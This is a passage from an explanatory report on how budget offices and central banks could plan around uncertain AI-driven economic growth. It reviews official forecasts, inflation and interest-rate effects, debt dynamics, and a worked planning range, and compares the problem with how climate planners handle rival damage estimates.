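A fan chart shows the central forecast as a line inside shaded bands that widen further into the future. The Bank of England made it famous with its inflation forecasts in 1996. Forecasters usually base the width of the bands on their past errors, then adjust by judgement. If they expect growth of 1.8% next year and typically miss by 1.6 points, the band that should contain the outcome 80% of the time runs from −0.2% to 3.8%.

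Past errors are a poor guide to ten years of growth under AI. If each year's error were unrelated to the next, the errors would largely cancel, and average growth over the decade would typically differ from the forecast by only 0.5 points. The chart would then imply about a 1% chance that growth averages at least 3.0%, the rate the US administration expects according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections*. The administration may well be too optimistic, but the 1% doesn't show that, because the calculation assumes that the forecasters have the trend right.

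The Bank of England could tilt its charts by joining halves of two bell curves with different widths. Suppose the most likely growth rate is 1.8%, with a spread of 1.5 points below it and 2.5 points above it to allow for AI. The median is then 2.4% and the mean is 2.6%, so forecasters who agree completely about AI could publish three different central figures, depending on whether they report the most likely rate, the median or the mean. A tilted chart has only one peak, so it can't represent a forecast like the one in the pooling examples, where growth is near 2% or near 18% and rarely in between.

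Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024, after most central banks had failed to foresee the inflation of 2021 and 2022. He recommended dropping the Bank's fan charts because they had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little information and attracted little public attention. He wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios alongside its central forecast. The scenarios would also show people how the Bank might respond if the economy took a different path.

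The ECB moved the same way through experience. It published mild and severe scenarios in 2020, when nobody knew how long the pandemic would last, and used scenarios again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Its 2025 strategy review made them a standard part of preparing decisions. Forecasters cannot use past forecast errors to decide how wide a range should be for AI, just as the ECB could not for the pandemic.

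A scenario can explain why growth would differ and what else would change with it, such as unemployment or interest rates. But it usually comes without a probability, so the planner has to supply one. The OBR has used scenarios alongside fan charts and sensitivity tests, which change one assumption at a time, since its first forecast in 2010 (*Fiscal risks and sustainability*, 2026).

### The numbers in official budgets

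The CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. In January, CBO (2026) forecast GDP growth of 1.8% a year in 2027 and 2028 and listed generative AI among the factors supporting it, without giving AI a separate figure. In its full outlook in February, the CBO estimated that AI would add 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. Fortune (2026) reported that this would make output 1% higher by 2036 than it would have been without AI.

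The CBO's estimate is slightly below even Acemoglu's range for GDP, 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, so it is hard to describe as the middle of the published estimates. A low figure may still be reasonable, because the CBO's underlying productivity trend already includes the gains from computers and the internet, and AI may partly replace those gains as they fade. A budget office also has reason to be slow to include a large gain in its forecast, because if the gain didn't come, Congress would have spent revenue the government never received.

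Other revisions can easily outweigh an effect this small. The same outlook lowers the previous projection of the working-age population in 2035 by 2.4 million, or about 1%, which roughly cancels the effect of AI. Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026) compared the CBO's 0.1 points with the administration's case for lower interest rates, which centers on a productivity boost from AI. An extra 0.1 points a year would give the Federal Reserve almost no more room to cut rates.

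In November 2025, the OBR cut its forecast for medium-term UK productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0%, even though it included a gain from AI. Resultsense's (2025) summary of the forecast puts that gain at 0.2 percentage points by 2030. Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* reports growth of 0.7% in 2026 and 0.8% in 2027, reaching 1.0% only in 2030. Without AI, trend growth in 2030 would be 0.8%, the same as the forecast for 2027.

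The OBR's figure is twice the CBO's, but the UK reaches that rate only in 2030, while the CBO's applies every year. If the UK contribution rises in equal steps from 2026, it averages 0.12 points over the five years, so the two offices' forecasts for the 2020s are close. Resultsense adds that AI's effect could be larger after 2030, but the OBR's forecast stops there, so a later gain doesn't affect the figures the OBR uses to judge the government's fiscal targets.

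Both offices also publish alternative scenarios. *Forecasting productivity*, a briefing paper, explains the OBR's approach and, according to OBR (2025), contains a central forecast and alternative scenarios. The alternatives matter because, in its October 2026 forecast, the OBR (2026) expected the government to meet its main fiscal target by a margin that was small relative to the risks.

The CBO's alternatives are narrower. *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* presents four scenarios for 2026 to 2036, each of which adds between $166 billion and $379 billion, or 0.7% to 1.6%, to a ten-year deficit total of $24.4 trillion. Scenarios of this size are useful for judging how sensitive the budget is to a small forecasting error, but they cover hardly any of the disagreement about AI, and none covers faster growth than expected.

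### Central banks without a number

Outside the US and UK budget offices, official assumptions are vaguer. The Bank of Canada includes limited gains from AI in its estimate of potential output. Economists at the international institutions have modelled AI in separate studies. Their figures range from about 0.2 percentage points a year in the IMF work on Europe to the 1.5 points assumed at the Bank for International Settlements.

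Philip Lane, a member of the ECB's executive board, has discussed the estimates in most detail. His *AI and the euro area economy* (2026) compares figures ranging from Acemoglu's 0.66% over ten years to a McKinsey study's 3.4 points a year, which includes other kinds of automation. The one estimate he cites for the euro area is 0.29 points. Lane doesn't adopt any of them, and expects the long-run debate to stay open for a long time. He looks instead at evidence on the next few years, such as an ECB survey in which the share of employees using AI at work rose from 26% in 2024 to 40% in 2025.

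In *AI and monetary policy*, Lane (July 2026) reviewed how AI could affect inflation and interest rates and concluded that the bank should respond to data as they arrive. That is sensible for a bank that can change its rate every few weeks, but it helps less with judging the trend, because it takes years of output data to tell apart even quite different estimates of AI's effect.

The Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, has been more optimistic. In an August speech, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) said that the potential for substantially higher growth was increasing. But he presented the size and timing of any productivity gain as open questions, and assigned them to a task force whose recommendations would not affect current decisions. He also rejected setting policy by a simple formula such as Taylor's rule, because economists don't understand the economy precisely enough.

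In November, Warsh described three scenarios, which Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes at length. In the first, AI raises productivity, workers and owners both benefit, and growth stays above its long-run average with nearly full employment. In the second, growth is similar, but automation raises unemployment. In the third, AI disappoints investors, share prices fall, and the economy slows before recovering without the productivity gains. Warsh called them illustrations rather than forecasts, and said the Fed's staff had begun using simple models to study such cases.

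One strength of the scenarios is that two of them have similar growth but very different labour markets, a difference that a planner who tracked only GDP would miss. But Warsh gave no growth rates or probabilities, and he left out inflation, which was his colleagues' biggest worry at the time.

### Warsh's argument and the 1990s

Warsh has argued since before his nomination that AI will hold inflation down. If workers produce more per hour, firms can raise wages without raising prices, and the economy can grow faster before it overheats. The Fed could then keep interest rates lower than it otherwise would.

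The usual precedent is Greenspan's decision in 1996 to wait instead of raising interest rates. Official figures showed weak productivity growth, but Greenspan thought they must be wrong. Profits were high and prices stable even though wages were rising, which is hard to explain unless workers were producing more per hour. The figures also implied that productivity in many service industries had been falling for years, despite heavy spending on computers.

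Later data supported him. *Lessons from Past Productivity Booms* (Ferguson, 2004) reports that labour productivity grew by about 3% a year after 1995, up from about 1.5% between 1973 and 1995. Nobody could have established this from the data available in 1996. With yearly variation of 1.5 points, one year of growth at the new rate would on average favour it over the old one by only 1.6 to 1. The odds would reach about 6 to 1 after three and a half years and 20 to 1 after six.

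In September 1999, economists were still arguing about whether the long productivity slowdown had ended. *Has the Productivity Boom Finally Arrived?* (Plosser, 1999) described the belief that it had as one held "in some corners". Greenspan was right early because he used evidence from profits and prices, and perhaps also because he was lucky, but a single success isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

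The precedent also gives less support to lower rates than it seems to. The productivity boom didn't lead Greenspan to cut rates. The Fed kept its main rate at 5.25% to 5.5% from early 1996 until the autumn of 1998, around 3 points or more above inflation, and had raised it to 6.5% by May 2000. The episode supports patience before raising rates when inflation is already falling.

A strong dollar and cheap oil after the Asian financial crisis also helped hold prices down in the late 1990s. John Williams, the president of the New York Fed and a co-author of several of the studies of interest-rate rules, is cautious about such episodes for this reason. In *Productivity growth and the challenge of real-time policymaking*, Williams (2026) calls understanding structural change as it happens one of the most fundamental challenges policymakers face. His examples include the late 1990s and two productivity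 slowdowns, each with a different result. In his account, the slowdown of the 1970s contributed to high inflation and unemployment, while the one after the early 2000s came without high inflation and helped push down the natural rate of interest.

Conditions in 2026 are less favourable than in 1996, when inflation was falling and computers were getting cheaper every year. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that in October 2026, US inflation rose and smartphone prices increased at the fastest pace on record. Many of Warsh's colleagues responded by signalling support for further rate rises.

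### Why inflation can rise first

AI adds to spending before it adds much to what the economy can produce. A company that builds a data centre buys chips, copper and electricity this year, but its customers may need several more years to reorganise their work. In the meantime, the builders compete with everyone else for supplies, including memory chips that would otherwise be available for phones.

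In *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (2026), the columnist Jonathan Levin objects to the chair's argument, calling lower inflation from AI a long-run bet and saying that AI is clearly adding to inflation now. Research by Fed staff supports his claim about current inflation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues find higher prices in industries that supply data centres directly, and only small effects of AI on productivity so far. They think the recent improvement in US productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

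AI also puts upward pressure on energy prices. Lane cites ECB research on an extreme case in which natural gas supplies all the electricity for AI data centres. In that case, gas prices could rise by around 9% in Europe and Asia by 2026, but AI accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the increase. In an IMF simulation, AI raises US electricity prices by up to 8.6% by 2030. Neither increase would cause high inflation by itself.

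Households could add to the pressure by saving less today if they expect AI to make them richer. The Minneapolis Fed reports that spending by people whose wealth has risen is already boosting the economy. Lane doubts that this effect will be large, because people don't know how big the gains will be or who will get them, they change their habits slowly, and some will save more in case they lose their jobs. If most of the gains go to owners of capital, spending will rise less, because the rich save a larger share of their income.

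Europe may have a milder version of the same problem. Most AI investment is in the US and China, so demand would rise less in Europe, but European firms would still pay more for chips and raw materials because of global demand.

Inflation should ease once firms have reorganised and can produce more with the same workers, but the timing is uncertain, and a central bank has to decide what to do in the meantime. It might worry that higher interest rates would discourage the investment that eventually brings inflation down. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation*, study this problem in a model where firms have to build up know-how before a new technology pays off. Measured TFP falls at first, and inflation rises immediately. In the model, a central bank that responds aggressively to inflation reduces the early boom in output and hours worked,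 but hardly slows adoption.

They also examined loans from large US banks. From 2023, credit commitments for investment grew about 6% more for firms in industries that supply the AI build-out than for other borrowers at the same bank, although the suppliers' loan rates rose by 0.4 percentage points more. This is weaker evidence than the model because strong demand for loans raises both the amount lent and the interest rate, so the two rising together doesn't show what a higher central bank rate would do. In addition, these borrowers supply AI equipment, while the model is about firms that use AI.

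### Interest rates after the boom

Lower inflation would not necessarily bring lower interest rates, because faster growth also raises the natural rate. Rugaber reports that three days before Warsh's November speech, Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said permanently faster productivity growth may make firms want to invest more, which could raise interest rates over time even if inflation declined.

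Lane shows that AI's long-run effect on the natural rate depends on whether AI has a level effect or a growth effect. If AI adds 1 percentage point a year to growth, the natural rate rises by 2 points in the standard model with the preferences that Korinek and Suh assume. If the gain stops after ten years (a level effect), the natural rate eventually falls back to where it started. If AI permanently speeds up innovation (a growth effect), the natural rate stays 2 points higher. A ten-year growth forecast can be identical in both cases, but a thirty-year bond should have a much higher yield in the second.

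The natural rate could also fall. Lane describes a case in which European investors invest in American and Chinese AI, and European firms benefit by licensing it instead of building their own. Incomes in Europe would rise while investment there declined. He also cites work by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which optimism about AI first produces an investment surge with high interest rates. Rates then drop sharply once capital is plentiful and most income goes to people who save a lot. A loss of confidence during this transition could cause a crash.

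A central bank therefore can't decide what to do from a growth figure alone. Suppose the bank expected GDP to grow by 1.8% this year, with supply and demand in balance, but GDP grows by 2.8%. The last column in the table applies the part of Taylor's rule that responds to the output gap.

| What AI did this year | Growth in what the economy can produce | Output gap | Change in the interest rate, points |
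|---|---|---|---|
| raised investment but not yet productivity | 1.8% | +1% | +0.5 |
| raised productivity and spending equally | 2.8% | 0 | 0 |
| raised productivity more than spending | 3.8% | −1% | −0.5 |

Critics of Warsh think the US is in the first row, while his argument for lower rates depends on the third. In the second row, if people come to expect the extra point of growth to last, the natural rate rises by 2 points in the standard model, and the bank has to raise its policy rate too. The evidence available in late 2026 fits the first row best, but it is a weak guide to which row will describe 2030.

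### Growth, interest rates and public debt

Finance ministries face the same ambiguity, because AI could raise both their revenue and their interest bill. A government's debt as a share of GDP changes each year by approximately

deficit before interest + (interest rate − growth rate) × debt as a share of GDP.

If AI raises growth by half a point and interest rates stay the same, the debt of a government that owes one year's GDP falls by an extra 0.5% of GDP each year. If rates instead rise by a full point, as in the standard model, debt grows by an extra 0.5% of GDP each year once the government has replaced its old bonds with new ones. Higher tax revenue would reduce the deficit before interest and could outweigh the effect of higher rates, but how much of that revenue the government keeps depends on what it spends.

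The CBO's long-term debt projections are highly sensitive to productivity growth and interest rates. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) describes two of the eight alternative scenarios the office published that year. With productivity growth half a percentage point above the baseline, federal debt levels off at 113% of GDP. If interest rates instead exceed the baseline by a gap that grows 0.05 percentage points a year, debt passes 200% of GDP. A lasting AI boom could raise both productivity growth and interest rates, so the favourable scenario is not a safe estimate of AI's effect on the debt.

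Economists outside the CBO have begun to vary several effects of AI at once. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) build long-term scenarios for federal debt from different combinations of faster productivity growth, job losses, greater inequality and a larger share of income for capital. The Brookings paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US* also allows for higher defence spending and for lower mortality, which means more years of pension payments. In the Yale Budget Lab's scenarios, as summarised by Axios, debt levels off as a share of the economy in the most optimistic case, which combines strong productivity growth with no mass unemployment. A treasury that adopts only the growth rate from that case is implicitly assuming no mass unemployment as well.

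## A planning range worked through step by step

Building a growth range takes eight steps: fix the quantity and period, convert the units, group the estimates by mechanism, attach probabilities to conditional results, pool the estimates, read off the percentiles, test the weights, and set dates and signals for revision. The example here applies these steps to US GDP as an illustration, not a forecast. The weights are invented, though one set closely matches surveyed economists' expectations, and a treasury would have to supply its own.

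### Quantity, period and units

The planning range is for average annual growth in real US GDP from 2027 to 2036. An average suits a budget better than the final year's rate because revenue over the decade depends on growth in every year.

The official baseline covers the same ten years. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects average growth of 1.8% a year, with federal debt rising from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036. CBO (2026) expects potential output to grow by 2.1% a year until 2030 and by 1.8% after that, so a planner with large payments due early should keep the yearly figures as well as the average.

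The next step is to convert every estimate into extra GDP growth and add it to growth without AI, which the example sets at 2%. TFP estimates first have to be divided by labour's share of income. The 2% is close to the consensus. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares nine official and private forecasts for 2025–2029. Eight are between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the White House budget office's is 2.8%. If a planner instead took the CBO's 1.8% and subtracted the 0.1 points it includes for AI, the starting point would be 1.7% and every outcome in the example would fall by 0.3 points.

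### Five outcomes

| Average growth | What AI does during the decade | Estimates nearby | US GDP after ten years (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | cuts costs in a small share of tasks | Acemoglu; Arnon | 122 |
| 2.5% | cuts costs in more tasks as firms slowly adopt it | Filippucci and colleagues, 2024; Goldman Sachs' dated forecast | 128 |
| 3.5% | spreads as widely as electricity or computers did | Hatzius and colleagues; the top of Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | 141 |
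| 5% | does much of today's office work, while people still limit the rest | Korinek and Suh's 20-year path with ordinary saving | 163 |
| 20% | replaces nearly all human labour within a few years | *GATE*; Korinek and Suh's 5-year path | 619 |

The planner weights each row as one mechanism, regardless of how many papers support it. Some estimates fall between rows, such as Aghion and Bunel's median, which comes to about 3% growth and could reasonably go in the row above or below.

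The 20% row is a round figure for an explosion that starts early. If it started late, the average over the decade would be much lower, closer to the 5% row.

### From conditional results to weights

Most of these outcomes depend on how far AI progresses, so each weight combines the estimated chance that AI reaches a given level with the estimated chance of a given growth rate if it does. The Budget Lab at Yale did something similar when it put survey forecasts of productivity into a simple budget model, but Axios notes that its economists presented the results as scenarios, not predictions.

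On average, the surveyed economists put the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress at about 40%, 45% and 15%. The table uses these rounded figures and divides each among the five growth rates.

| AI progress by 2030 | 2% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5% | 20% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Moderate | 8 | 24 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 45 |
| Rapid | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
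| All | 35 | 40 | 17 | 7 | 1 | 100 |

The individual cells are invented, but they reproduce the main survey results. Median growth is 2% with slow progress, 2.5% with moderate progress and 3.5% with rapid progress, all within 0.2 percentage points of the economists' medians for 2025–2029. The bottom row gives an 8% chance of growth of 5% or more, while the economists' pooled forecast gives a 10% chance of growth above 4.6%.

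Adding up each column gives the bottom row, which is a linear pool of the three scenarios. We call these the cautious weights.

A planner more impressed by recent AI might choose bold weights of 20, 35, 22, 15 and 8, the last being the percentage chance of 20% growth. Even if rapid progress in AI were certain, the table would imply a chance of only one in fifteen, or 7%. A planner who chooses 8% must therefore also believe that very capable AI does more for growth than the surveyed economists think.

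### Reading off the range

To find a percentile, the planner adds up the weights, starting from the lowest outcome, until the total reaches that percentage. With the cautious weights, the running totals are 35, 75, 92, 99 and 100, so the 10th percentile is 2% growth, the 50th is 2.5% and the 90th is 3.5%.

| Weights | On 2%, 2.5%, 3.5%, 5% and 20% | 10th percentile | 50th | 90th | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
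| Cautious | 35, 40, 17, 7, 1 | 2% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| Bold | 20, 35, 22, 15, 8 | 2% | 2.5% | 5% | 4.4% |
| Equal | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 2% | 3.5% | 20% | 6.6% |

The low end is the same under all three sets of weights, while the top ranges from 3.5% to 20%. Small changes in the weights can move the top. If a cautious planner shifts three percentage points of probability from 2.5% growth to 5% growth, the top rises from 3.5% to 5%. If a bold planner raises the chance of 20% growth from 8% to 11%, the top rises from 5% to 20%.

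With equal weights, the chance of explosive growth again depends on how many rows the list has. Splitting the 2% row in two would cut that chance from one in five to one in six.

The steady low end is less reassuring than it looks, because the list has no outcome below 2%. The CBO's forecast of 1.8% is lower than that, as is the 10th percentile of the economists' pooled forecast for 2025–2029, at 0.7%. One remedy is to spread out each outcome to allow for ordinary forecasting errors, typically about 0.5 percentage points for a ten-year average. The cautious range then becomes 1.6%, 2.5% and 4.1%; the bold range 1.8%, 2.9% and 5.6%; and the equal-weight range 1.9%, 3.5% and 20%. The low end now varies a little, but far less than the top.

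### Why explosive growth works better as a stress case

Suppose a planner starts with weights of 36, 40, 17 and 7 and gives 20% growth no chance at all. Mean growth is 2.67% and the median is 2.5%. The planner then moves two percentage points of probability from 2% growth to 20% growth. The mean rises by

0.02 × (20 − 2) = 0.36 points,

to 3.03%. The median is still 2.5% and the 90th percentile is still 3.5%.

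That small change is worth more than three times the CBO's entire allowance for AI. Someone could also use it to defend the 3.0% growth that AEI says the administration expects, even though growth has only a 26% chance of reaching 3% in this example. The effect on the expected size of the economy is even larger. If today's GDP is 100, a 2% chance of reaching 619 instead of 122 in ten years adds about 10% of today's GDP to expected GDP at that point.

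If the planner removes the 20% outcome and rescales the other weights to add up to 100, the three sets of weights give much closer results. The median is 2.5% under all three, and the 90th percentile is 3.5% with the cautious weights and 5% with the other two. The planner can then publish a range from 2% to either 3.5% or 5%, with a median of 2.5%, and state beside it that explosive growth has a disputed chance of perhaps 1% to 8%. Readers who think explosive growth is more likely than that can see what the range leaves out, whereas a mean of 2.8% or 4.4% would hide the disagreement.

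### Choosing a growth figure for the budget

A budget needs one growth figure, and the best choice depends on how much is lost when growth turns out lower or higher than assumed. Suppose a treasury is choosing between 2%, 2.5% and 3.5%. Each half point of growth below the assumed figure counts as a loss of 1, because the government has promised money it will not collect. Each half point above it counts as a loss of 0.4, because some taxes or spending cuts turn out to be unnecessary. The table leaves out the 20% case and rescales the remaining weights.

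| Budget assumes | Loss if growth is 2% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5% | Expected loss, cautious weights | Expected loss, bold weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | **0.54** | 0.83 |
| 2.5% | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.63 | **0.73** |
| 3.5% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.95 | 1.61 |

The cautious weights favour 2% and the bold weights favour 2.5%. A simple rule explains the difference. Raising the assumption by half a point saves 0.4 if growth turns out higher and costs 1 if it doesn't, so it is worth doing only if the chance that growth will *not* be higher is below

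0.4 ÷ (1 + 0.4) = 29%.

The chance of 2% growth is 35% with the cautious weights and 22% with the bold ones. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the threshold would be 50% and the best assumption would be the median, so a planner would be right to aim for the middle of the likely outcomes, as the CBO does.

Minimax regret can use the same losses without any weights.

| Budget assumes | Regret if growth is 2% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5% | Largest regret |
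|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.5% | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | **1.0** |
| 3.5% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Minimax regret narrowly selects 2.5%, and adding a budget that assumes 5% would not change the choice. The rule would select 2% instead if each half point of excess growth cost less than a third as much as a half point of shortfall.

A committee split evenly between the cautious and bold weights would find an expected loss of 0.68 for both 2% and 2.5%, so it could spend a long time arguing about the weights when either choice would serve it equally well. The costs deserve more of its attention, and there is some evidence on them.

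Dynan and colleagues estimate that an extra half point of TFP growth a year would lower federal debt after thirty years by 39% of GDP. Only 2 points of that come from higher revenue relative to GDP, and 7 from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt. The other 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. In the past, governments have let most spending outside the largest benefit programmes keep up with GDP, so a large part of those 30 points might never appear. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US* (2026) finds that side effects of an AI boom, such as longer lives and higher interest rates, could offset more than half of the improvement in the deficit. A government that plans for too little growth therefore forgoes less than the headline figures suggest. This supports setting the cost of excess growth well below 1, but it does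 not support 0.4 in particular.

None of the three budgets would stabilise the debt. Growth would have to reach 5% to 6% to do that without changes in taxes or spending, according to Ma (2026) in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*.

### Testing the 2.5% budget against the stress case

At 20% growth, the same formula gives losses of 14.4 for the 2% budget, 14.0 for the 2.5% budget and 13.2 for the 3.5% budget. These losses are so similar that putting the 20% case back, with its 1% or 8% chance, would not change either choice. The stress case is more useful for testing the rest of the budget, since it gives no reason to assume higher growth.

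Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario shows what the start of such a boom might look like. In 2030, GDP is 32% larger than it would have been without AI, but total labour income is only 0.5% larger, while capital income is 81% larger. Suppose the government taxes labour income at 25% and capital income at 15% (invented rates). Its revenue is 24% higher than it would have been without AI, but makes up under 20% of GDP instead of 21%. Unemployment is 11.9% instead of 3.8%. A treasury that had planned for 2.5% growth would have plenty of money, but could lack the laws, staff and computer systems to get it to people who had lost their jobs.

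Some of this strain could occur without explosive growth. In the most disruptive of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, annual growth rises by only 1 percentage point, to about 3%. But unemployment gradually rises by 2 points, the share of adults in the labour force falls by 4 points, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. A planner who tested the labour market only against 20% growth would miss this scenario, which is well inside the planning range.

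The budget also needs a test against low growth. If the AI boom collapses and growth averages 1%, GDP after ten years is 110 instead of the 128 assumed in the 2.5% budget. The loss is 3 for the 2.5% budget and 2 for the 2% budget.

### Commitments that can be undone

After ten years, an economy growing 2.5% a year is 5% larger than one growing 2%. If the government collects a fifth of GDP, the extra revenue is about 0.1% of today's GDP in the first year and 1.2% in the tenth. A treasury can limit its permanent promises, such as pensions and tax rates, to what 2% growth would pay for, and use any revenue beyond that for projects it approves in stages or tax cuts that expire.

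Reversible commitments change the best choice as well as the risk. If they halve the cost of each half point of shortfall, from 1 to 0.5, the threshold rises from 29% to 44%, and even the cautious weights favour 2.5%. However, a tax cut that may expire encourages long-term investment less than a permanent one does.

In the stress case, the reversible step is to draft the law and build the payment system for supporting displaced workers before an explosion happens. Suppose, using invented numbers, that failing to support these workers during an explosion would do damage of 100. The preparation costs 2 and prevents 70 of the damage. Adding a full reserve costs another 8 and prevents the remaining 30. The preparation is worthwhile if the chance of an explosion is above 2.9%, and the reserve is worthwhile if the chance is above 27%. A planner who accepts the bold weights should prepare but not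 build the reserve. Under the cautious weights, the preparation is worthwhile only if it would also help in an ordinary recession, which it probably would.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends choosing preparations by two criteria, whether they are useful in many possible futures and whether they protect cheaply against the most severe ones. These criteria would lead to the same conclusion. Sarma and colleagues point out that unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislative and administrative work, so governments need to start before mass layoffs occur. They also warn that the threat of a catastrophe can justify almost any spending. Comparing costs with probabilities, as in this example, sets a limit, but that limit depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

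### Dates and signals for revision

The budget should have a fixed review date, such as each February, when the CBO usually publishes its outlook. Most early reviews will have little new to consider, because Korinek and colleagues' scenarios hardly differ until after 2027. Early 2029 is a sensible time for a deeper review, since data for all of 2028 will be available by then.

Signals can bring a review forward. The same scenarios suggest where to set them.

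| By 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in labour's share of income, points | 0.6 | 3.9 | 14.8 |
| Change in office and professional employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among those workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

A planner might call a review if labour's share fell by 2 points or if office and professional employment fell by 2%, since both figures are roughly halfway between modest and substantial change. If labour's share fell by 9 points, or such employment fell by 13%, the planner would have reason to start acting on the stress case.

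GDP growth makes a poor trigger. Suppose the trigger is any year with growth of at least 4%. If the trend is 2.5% and annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the chance of a false alarm is 17% each year, and the chance of at least one in ten years is 85%. If the trend has risen to 5%, the trigger still fails to go off in about a quarter of years.

Opinions differ on how automatic a trigger should be. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* favours signposts agreed in advance, because a government without an explicit process tends to react to whichever risk is getting attention. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic trip wires. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable without dramatic change in policy, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

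A reasonable compromise is for the signal to trigger a review within a fixed time without determining the result. The review can be short, because the budget depends mainly on whether the chance of growth staying near 2%, excluding an explosion, is still above 29%. Moving up from 2.5% to 3.5% would require the chance of growth at or below 2.5% to fall below 29%, and it is 60% even under the bold weights. Unemployment benefits are a good exception. Statisticians measure unemployment every month, so a law can extend benefits automatically when it rises.

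### How climate planners handle rival damage estimates

Climate planners have worked with a similar disagreement for decades. The integrated assessment models they use, which link the economy to emissions, warming and the resulting damage, give very different estimates of that damage.

In 2010, a US government working group averaged three models, DICE, FUND and PAGE, with equal weight and put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $21. It also published a figure of $65, from the 95th percentile of the results, to represent worse damage than expected. This is much like a planning range with a stress case. But the $21 depended on discounting future damage at 3% a year, and the same average came to about $5 at 5% and $35 at 2.5%. Averaging the models settled only part of the disagreement, because the choice of discount rate could still change the answer sevenfold. In 2023, the US Environmental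 Protection Agency used newer damage studies and a 2% discount rate, and its central figure was $190.

Ye and colleagues kept rival cases separate when they added AI to the DICE climate-economy model. They tried 2,000 combinations of values for three uncertain inputs about AI's emissions and its help in adapting to climate change, separately for AI as a modest technology and AI as a new industrial revolution. With weak climate policy, the climate damage due to AI is equivalent to a permanent loss of 1.6% of consumption in the modest case and 23% in the revolutionary one, so the average of about 12% doesn't describe either case.

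The best policies differ much less between the two cases than the damage does. In 2100, with weak climate policy, an extra tonne of carbon dioxide does $376 of damage in the modest case and $4,107 in the revolutionary one. The best carbon taxes for that year are closer together, at $291 and $557, because a well-chosen tax prevents most of the warming that would make further emissions so harmful. A tax of $424, halfway between the two, would be 46% too high in the modest case and 24% too low in the revolutionary one. A planner could tolerate either error and correct it later. It likewise makes sense to compare the best US budget policy in each case before trying to reconcile the growth forecasts.

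Climate economists have also tried methods that avoid probabilities. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) reviews these methods and finds that planning for the worst case is often too conservative. It also describes how minimax regret has been applied to climate policy and to investment in agricultural research. The most common approach is still to change one model or input at a time and check whether the conclusion holds. The review concludes that none of these methods gives policymakers a unique answer.

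### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed robust decision making for problems in which people cannot agree on probabilities. The analyst starts with a proposed plan instead of a forecast, simulates it on a computer in many possible futures, and looks for what the futures in which it fails have in common. The planner then changes the plan to deal with those failures and runs it again. People who disagree about how likely each future is may still agree on a plan that works in most of them.

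In the budget example, suppose a budget fails if its loss is above 1. The 2% budget fails when growth is 3.5% or 5%, and the 3.5% budget fails in every case except 3.5% growth. The 2.5% budget fails only when growth is 5%. The planner could therefore keep the 2.5% budget and add a rule for fast growth, such as returning part of any unexpected revenue to taxpayers after three years of growth above 3.5%. If the rule cut the loss at 5% growth from 2 to 1, the budget would pass in all four cases.

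*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses the method with several integrated assessment models, without assigning them probabilities. It finds that a policy that has to perform well in all the models cuts emissions faster.

The result depends on the loss limit for failure. If the limit were 0.9 instead of 1, the 2.5% budget would also fail at 2% growth, so it would fail in two of the four cases, the same as the 2% budget.

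Counting failures also implicitly brings probabilities back in, because it gives every growth rate on the list equal weight. If the analyst added growth rates of 4% and 4.5%, the 2.5% budget would fail in three cases out of six, and so would the 3.5% budget, which looked much worse before. The comparison would change only because the list had more cases of fast growth, even though nothing about the economy had changed.

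The futures can also be too similar. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* describes an earlier climate study that used a single model, DICE, with three values for the climate's sensitivity and three for the damage from warming. The nine resulting futures all had the same underlying structure. Simulations based only on Acemoglu's formula would have the same weakness, however many were run.

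If the planner adds explosive growth of 20% to the list, all three budgets have losses above 13, so they fail under any reasonable limit. The planner then can't use the method to find a robust growth figure, but can still use it to compare tax and benefit rules that would keep working if labour income stopped growing with the economy.
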